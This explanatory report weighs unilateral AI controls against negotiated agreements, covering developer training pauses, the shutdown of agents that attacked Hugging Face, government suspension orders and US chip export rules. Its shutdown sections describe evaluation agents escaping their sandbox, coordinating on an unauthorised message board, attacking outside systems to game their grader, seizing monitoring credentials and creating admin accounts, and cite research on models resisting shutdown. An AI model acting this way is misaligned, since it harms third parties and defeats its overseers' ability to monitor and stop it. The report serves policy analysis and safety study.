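# Whether unilateral technical control can make AI safe without negotiated agreements

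## What unilateral control and negotiated agreement mean

Companies in several countries build advanced AI systems, and many researchers, officials and executives want limits on how those companies build and use them. Unilateral control means that one developer or government imposes such a limit by its own power, without anyone else's promise. In a negotiated agreement, two or more parties accept obligations in exchange for each other's, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The dispute is over how much safety unilateral control can provide without negotiated agreements.

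Two AI companies delayed training models in the autumn of 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation.

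Both companies acted on their own authority, and both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Neither could stop anyone else's training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that even if Anthropic and most of its peers operated with complete safety, "the defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk.

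### What a control can take hold of

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During a training run, computers feed data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. This happens in a data centre, a building that holds thousands of AI chips (processors designed for training and running models). Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Frontier developers are the companies whose models are at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. They pay for the training run, but afterwards anyone with enough chips and a copy of the weights, even a stolen one, can run the model.

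Someone who wants to limit AI could go after the data, the algorithms, the finished weights or the compute. Compute gives the best grip, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because of four properties:

1. It is detectable. A large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in one large facility that draws a great deal of power.
2. It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, and a seller can decline to hand it over.
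3. It is quantifiable. People can measure computing power, report it and check the report.
4. Its supply chain is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns).

Ideas and code are harder to track and control than chips. Anyone who reads a published paper can learn its method, and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Programs can be copied almost for free, without removing the original. So a government that wants to see who is developing advanced AI, or influence who can, does better to focus on chips.

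But this argument shows only that compute is easier to control than ideas, not that controlling compute is enough. If a dangerous system could eventually be trained with little compute, no limit on large training runs would apply to it.

### The ground between acting alone and a treaty

Few real arrangements are purely unilateral or purely negotiated. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities include both commitments that hold regardless of what competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. For instance, once a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its "ASL-3" protections, one of its graded tiers of safeguards. The industry recommendations include that each developer, at certain levels of capability, make a "strong argument" that catastrophic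 harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic commits to pressing for these recommendations but not to following them alone, although an earlier version of the policy had presented some of them as unilateral commitments.

A conditional pledge, in which a company promises to hold back if its competitors do, is a step closer to agreement. The company still makes its own decision and judges for itself whether its competitors have met the condition. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", so one developer's internal rules now formally address its rivals' conduct. If a competitor makes a matching pledge, and each company keeps its word because the other does, the two have an agreement even though neither has signed anything.

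Coalitions fall between unilateral control and negotiated agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan that covers much of this spectrum. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though Amodei thinks some of these would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states, "to the extent this is possible". In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would set and enforce standards to make military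 AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. The cartel would be a negotiated agreement among its members, but a country outside it would face exclusion from lucrative markets, which is much closer to unilateral control by a group.

Rules that a government imposes on foreign firms belong at the unilateral end, however many countries they affect. A chip export control, for example, is a law that requires a licence to send chips abroad. It stops foreign buyers from lawfully getting chips without a licence, but it doesn't involve any promise from them or give them anything in return.

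Domestic law is harder to classify because the answer depends on whose perspective we take. Amodei wants a statute that lets the US government block the release, and even the internal training, of models that pose an unacceptable risk. It would bind every frontier company in the country, which would address the problem of a single US company defecting. To the Chinese government, it would look like one state restricting its own industry, with no obligation on anyone else.

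### Four dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks by kind of harm into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. To decide whether one party can manage a risk alone, it is more useful to ask whose system causes the risk and who would have to act.

A developer can lose control of its own system. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm just as misaligned, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked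 computers. This is only one executive's forecast. Unilateral control is strongest when a developer's own system is the problem, because the developer has the machines, the weights and the authority to stop the run. Whether stopping the run works is a technical matter, and stopping the agents gets harder if they are already running on someone else's computers.

People can also misuse a system that does what its users ask, for example to break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse such requests and cut off the customer, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the model's risks then spread across borders irreversibly, and its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. A developer can therefore restrain misuse of its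 own models while it keeps their weights private, but it has no control over an equally capable model whose weights another developer has published.

A company has almost no direct means of stopping another party from building a dangerous system in the first place, but it can set an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the mechanism he relies on, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies he or she turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible and requires no agreement. However, the evidence is the testimony of the person running the strategy, without outside measurement, and the mechanism gives no leverage over a rival that doesn't compete for the same recruits.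 Governments can do more, by withholding chips or, at the extreme, by using force.

Last, rivalry can do harm, through haste or through war. Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about how. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already drives companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. The collection's editors think the disagreement depends mainly on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. If it does, a faster race would reduce the openness that Kreps's remedy requires.

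Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them could provoke a preventive attack even if the feared capability is imaginary. Unilateral control is poorly suited to reducing this fear. A government that cuts off a rival's chips may slow the rival down, but may also convince it that the two are in a race. Reassurance works only if the rival is convinced by it, and Mueller's examples are transparency and agreements to share technology.

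### Coverage, reliability and durability

The rest of this report sorts the evidence using three tests that do not come from the literature. Coverage is the share of dangerous systems or activities that a control reaches. Reliability is whether the control works when someone uses it, including against a person or system that resists. Durability is how long the control keeps working as technology gets cheaper and others adapt.

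One example is a car immobiliser, which prevents an engine from starting without the right coded key. Its coverage is the share of cars that have one, so an older car without one gains no protection. Its reliability is whether it still prevents the engine from starting when a thief with tools tries, which is a harder test than the owner's in the driveway. Its durability is the number of years before a gadget that defeats it is cheap enough for ordinary thieves. Owners can fit the device without any thief's consent, but they have no right to fit one in a neighbour's car.

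Anthropic's delay has mixed results on the same tests. It covers only one company, but within that company it is about as reliable as a control can be, since all anyone has to do is not start the run. Its durability is modest, because whoever imposes a unilateral restriction can lift it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the postponement will last at least six weeks and may grow longer, and that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

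### The case for each

The main advantage of acting alone is speed, because a company that restrains itself doesn't have to win a vote and no rival can block it. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September 2026 and had begun working with them by the end of November. Stanton reports that federal legislation in the United States stayed largely stalled over the same months. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever a new Congress might enact.

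A state that acts unilaterally also doesn't have to trust its rival, which may matter more when the two are hostile. Vaynman and Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so inspectors checking compliance would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. A control that doesn't rely on the rival's promises avoids this problem. Amodei made a similar argument about chips in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He said that China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period probably falls within those years, so there is "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry in the meantime. A restriction that lasts only a few years could then cover the critical period without China's agreement, but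 only if he is right about the timing.

One argument for negotiated agreements is that no single party controls all AI. A developer's own care doesn't make a competitor's model safe, and no government can recall weights that someone has published abroad. Another argument is that several developers might prefer to slow down together, but each might refuse to do so alone because the others would take its customers and its lead. Mutual obligations weaken that reason to refuse, since the others must slow down too. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company slowing down alone can't expect.

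Some proposals make little sense without agreement among developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. One company can keep to such a limit in its own laboratory, but the limit protects people in general only if every other developer able to exceed it does the same.

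Amodei wants both kinds of control: mandatory rules at home, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, and tight security around weights. He runs Anthropic, which could gain from rules on its competitors and from a shortage of chips in China, and he acknowledges that critics have accused it of regulatory capture, meaning the bending of public rules to private advantage. These interests are a reason to scrutinise which rules he favours, but they don't affect the argument about the lone defector, which doesn't depend on who makes it.

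## Shutting down an AI system

A modern AI system has no single off switch, even for its own developer, whose unilateral control ought to be strongest here. One model may run as thousands of separate copies, and agents built on it may hold passwords to other machines. To shut the system down, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, revoke the system's access, stop the running copies, secure the weights and confirm that no copy still runs.

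The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a well-documented test of these steps. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could break into computer systems, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It meant the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these then joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

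Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but their assignment did not cover the company's response to the incident. The evidence on the shutdown therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect, although its account includes several embarrassing delays.

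### Noticing the problem

The operator's own staff are best placed to notice a problem first, because they can see what the agents are doing while outsiders see only the effects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed, or failed to act on, several such signs.

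Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion, removed the attacker from its systems and replaced the stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys). When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report explains that the connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

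An intrusion in Australia went unnoticed for longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems also failed to detect it. The known harm was limited because the portal held aggregate figures rather than patients' medical histories. But a developer cannot shut down an agent during an intrusion that it discovers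 only weeks afterwards.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which scans models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but it isn't a demanding test, because the company had used this incident to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

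### Deciding to stop

An alert doesn't stop an AI system if the people who receive it decide to let the system keep running. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and found that agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

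Staff had a second chance to stop the agents on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added other protections. They resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

People understandably hesitate to stop a run, because many alerts are false alarms, stopping wastes the work already done, and whoever is on call at the weekend may not feel entitled to decide. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, and now expects the staff who receive one to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also clarifying who may pause or end a run and who may approve a restart, and is working on software that would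 end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

The new default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which seems right when a mistake could spread to other companies' computers. It is less clear how well the default works under pressure. OpenAI has already used it, in the September incident that led the company to delay training.

### Revoking access and stopping the runs

Once the decision to shut down is made, speed matters. The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. An agent that controls the monitoring tool could, in principle, keep the people trying to stop it from seeing what it is doing.

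Responders have to revoke access as well as stop the runs, because access can outlast the run that obtained it. On the same day, agents from a different internal model used keys that earlier runs had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories used as message boards. Later that day they blocked the evaluation from running.

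Other companies had to do some of the work. Only Hugging Face could cancel its own credentials and repair its own software, and it had done both before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The attack had also begun to subside without any shutdown. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. The agents were attacking in order to fool the evaluation's scoring system, and they had found little that helped them do so. OpenAI can't take credit for either development, and if the runs had been longer, the agents might have continued until the company noticed them.

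When the victim doesn't know about an intrusion, it can't fix the vulnerability until the operator tells it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The Australian side was also slow. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

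Shutdown is also harder when a model runs on a customer's own servers, because the customer has to stop it and may refuse if they profit from the model or depend on it. In July the agents set up footholds on machines outside OpenAI, but OpenAI could cut off the agents directing those footholds because they ran in its own evaluations.

### Securing the weights and finding every copy

Stopping a run leaves the model's weights in storage, so the model can be run again. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack and locking down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint (a version of the weights saved partway through training) from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

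OpenAI took ten days after the alert to find a version it had missed, even though it had authority over its own research systems and strong reasons to be thorough. It has since moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys.

A developer can search its own storage for copies of a model, but not a thief's storage or that of everyone who has downloaded a published model. Before anyone had identified the attacker, Hugging Face thought the attacker's agents might be running on either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. If it had been an open-weight model, no developer could have ended the attack by switching the model off. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

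The same property also helped the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, where no outside company could interrupt the work. Because a model that nobody can switch off is useful to defenders in an emergency as well as to attackers, it is hard to support universal shutdown without reservations.

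### The off-switch game

Shutting down an AI system is harder if the system works against it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests. One response is better security, and another is to design a system that has its own reason to let people stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human choose between allowing the action and switching it off. The human knows U, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. Both receive the same payoff, so the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human.

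If the robot decides alone, it acts when the average value of U is positive and otherwise switches itself off. Its expected payoff is max(E[U], 0), where E means the average weighted by probability. If it waits, a human who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so the expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's gain from accepting the veto is the difference:

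E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to U being +10 and a 40% chance to U being −20. Acting would yield an average of 6 − 8 = −2, so on its own the robot would switch itself off and get 0. If it accepts a veto from the human, who knows which value is correct, it gets +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 6.

If the robot is certain that U is +10, it gets 10 whether it waits or not, so it gains nothing by waiting because it has nothing to learn from the human. If the human also wrongly vetoes 10% of the time, waiting and accepting any veto yields only 9 on average, so the robot does better to go ahead.

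A robot that is unsure whether an action is good can still do better by waiting for a human who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose, as before, that a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20, but that the human blocks every bad action and also 10% of good ones. If p is the probability that the action is good, waiting yields 9p and acting at once yields 10p − 20(1 − p). Waiting is better until p reaches 20/21, or about 95%. Above that, the robot will calculate that it should ignore the off switch, even though it may be wrong.

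The robot is willing to be switched off because it is uncertain about the value of its actions, so this safeguard fails when the robot is confident and mistaken. If it is certain that an action is worth +10 when the real value is −20, it calculates no benefit from asking first, even though this is when people most need the switch.

The game also assumes that the robot shares the human's goals, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee this. The agents in July were pursuing a passing score. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. If a system's only goal is its score, a human's objection carries no information about that goal, so the game gives the system no reason to wait. The result is best read as a target for designers, not as a description of the systems that companies now have to shut down.

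### When a government orders the stop

Governments can also order a company to switch a model off, and the United States did something close to that in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the access was gone and that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

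A government can shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users in about a day if one company within its jurisdiction hosts the model and obeys. It is harder to judge whether this shutdown was justified. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the problem to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view, but it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

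As Anthropic described it, the order restricted access to the models. It didn't require the company to delete the weights, and US employees could keep using the models. That may be enough to deal with misuse by foreign customers, but it would do nothing about a model that was dangerous inside the company.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the suspension also caused frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, where companies were starting to use such models to find and fix software flaws. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. But as more essential services come to depend on a model, officials and executives will need stronger evidence before they dare to switch it off, and gathering that evidence takes time.

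Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

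This procedure gives the provider more chance to respond than Anthropic had in June, but it is likely to be slower. It also works by controlling market access, so a provider could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it elsewhere. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so controlling market access would have had little effect on it.

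Australia had even fewer options after the Medicare breach. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his government set up a task force to investigate, among other things, whether anyone had broken the law. The government could repair its own portal, but the agent belonged to a foreign company, and only that company or a government with authority over it could have stopped the run.

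An operator can secure its own AI systems by shutting them down, provided it detects the problem quickly and no copies exist elsewhere. OpenAI didn't detect the problem quickly enough in July, and Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. Shutdown doesn't work against a foreign developer that doesn't want to stop, unless a government controls something the developer needs. The June order was an export control directive, and the United States uses the same kind of law to keep advanced chips from foreign buyers.

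## Restricting who can buy or rent AI chips

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, is an American company, so the US government can forbid it to sell them to buyers in China. No other government has as much power over AI hardware. But other companies make Nvidia's chips, and a Chinese company that can't buy them legally may be able to smuggle them, rent them in another country or use Chinese chips instead. How well such a ban works therefore depends on what other governments and many companies do.

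### From lithography machines to rented servers

Companies in at least five places contribute to an advanced AI chip before anyone trains a model on it.

| Step | What happens | Leading companies | Who has direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Machines coat, etch and inspect the wafers | Tokyo Electron; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Japan; United States |
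| Fabrication | A plant turns the wafers into processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacks of memory chips feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Design | Engineers design the processor and its software | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Cloud rental | Customers use the chips over a network | Data-centre operators in many countries | The country where the data centre stands |

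An order to Nvidia covers only the design step. It wouldn't prevent ASML from selling machines to a Chinese chipmaker, SK Hynix from selling it memory, or TSMC from fabricating a Chinese company's design. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists TSMC among the fabricators of AI chips for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and notes that TSMC was under investigation for making them.

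To control the other steps, the US government can persuade its allies to adopt matching rules, or it can apply its own law to their companies. The second method causes resentment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay that opposes the whole policy, describes how the first US chip controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. Both countries were still resisting parts of those controls almost three years later.

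### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Before shipping anything, a seller must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. AI chips above a certain performance fall under entry 3A090 of the control list. If the item, destination, recipient or use triggers a licence requirement, the seller must apply to BIS, which decides under a published policy. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS will normally refuse, or "case-by-case review", in which it weighs each application. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with listed US goods without a BIS licence.

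These rules would achieve little if they applied only to goods leaving the United States, since a chip can go from TSMC's plant in Taiwan to a server builder in Malaysia without entering US territory. US law therefore also covers foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts. The foreign direct product rule can cover even a product with no US parts, if the manufacturer made it directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that relies on equipment derived from them. TSMC's plants use American tools, so BIS can require a licence for an AI chip made there even when the seller and the buyer are foreign.

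BIS can't station officers in every foreign factory and warehouse, so it relies on companies' fear of fines and of losing American tools, software and customers. That threat is serious for TSMC or ASML, which depend on all three, but much less so for a new shell company created to resell a single consignment of servers.

### What the United States has allowed and forbidden

The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July, but that China then restricted H20 imports.

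In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December it loosened controls further by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

The terms came in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Mondaq (2026) explains that BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with several conditions:

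- The total processing power exported to China and Macau has to stay below half of what the supplier ships to US customers for use at home.
- The seller has to certify that the sale won't delay deliveries to US customers.
- A third-party laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export.
- The seller has to submit the buyer's procedures for keeping unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

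A separate 25% tariff applies when such chips enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, which gives the US government a share of the sale. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

BIS approved sales that would use much of that room. According to congressional committee figures reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* adds that a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

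The number of approvals is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power China gained. It shows what the US government was willing to permit, but the Chinese government can still block the chips. In February, while US security reviews were still under way, China had not settled its own import rules.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. Until November 2026, US rules generally permitted this, so a developer that couldn't import chips could still train models on them.

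BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule against remote access to GPUs, dated 15 November and "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It was filed for public inspection the next day and took effect on the 19th. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the main requirement. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

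The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to add up the power of different chips. An Nvidia H100 or H200 counts for roughly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. That is low enough to affect large training runs. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by listing one large cluster as several small ones. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips might be useful for serving customers, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

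The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. If an operator starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS considers this a transfer that requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already renting above that amount have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS separately requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

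WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose these restrictions. BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill, which Congress never passed, to give it authority over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

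Even if the courts uphold the rule, BIS will depend on foreign operators for information about who is renting their chips. If an operator won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, which gives the exporter a strong reason to refuse the sale. This pressure is less useful for chips already in place than for new ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without some way to check customers' identities. Foreign governments can require disclosures that BIS can't easily obtain. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November that data centres there would have to report their chip imports and power use.

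### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was preparing to write stricter controls into law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

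The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, which might settle the doubts about BIS's authority. Eastland reported that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described it as permanent. The Chip Security Act, also in the package, would require exported chips to be trackable.

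The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and combines negotiation with unilateral control more openly than any earlier measure. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the act would compel US allies to stop selling this equipment to China. In the version Eastland described, US officials would first negotiate with key allies, and the administration would then impose controls directly on foreign companies. An ally that adopted matching rules during the talks would presumably keep its own licensing system, while companies from an ally that refused would face US rules.

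The talks matter because an allied government has enforcement powers that the United States lacks. Dutch officials can stop shipments at the port, inspect ASML's records and prosecute its managers. If the Dutch government is unwilling, the US can only threaten ASML from abroad. That threat is credible for now because ASML's machines contain American components, but using it repeatedly would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design machines without American components, even if that took a long time.

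Allied companies could also lose revenue. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier draft of the bill would have barred companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current draft would allow it with US permission. Restricting servicing is a valuable form of control because lithography machines need regular maintenance, so withdrawing the engineers can affect even machines sold years ago.

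The MATCH Act could produce a real agreement between the United States and its allies, even if the allies agreed under pressure. China would promise nothing, so from its perspective the control would still be unilateral, with more governments imposing it.

### Enforcing the rules

BIS has a small budget. CNAS put it at $191 million in mid-2025, when the White House was asking Congress for $313 million for the next fiscal year. Only part of the budget goes to enforcement, and that part had been shrinking after inflation while BIS's duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. According to Mondaq, the spending bill for fiscal year 2026 set aside at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on who uses AI chips and for what.

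Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, is an example of how slowly enforcement can move. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia counted the processors at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. About 50,000 processors, worth roughly $1.7 billion, are therefore unaccounted for.

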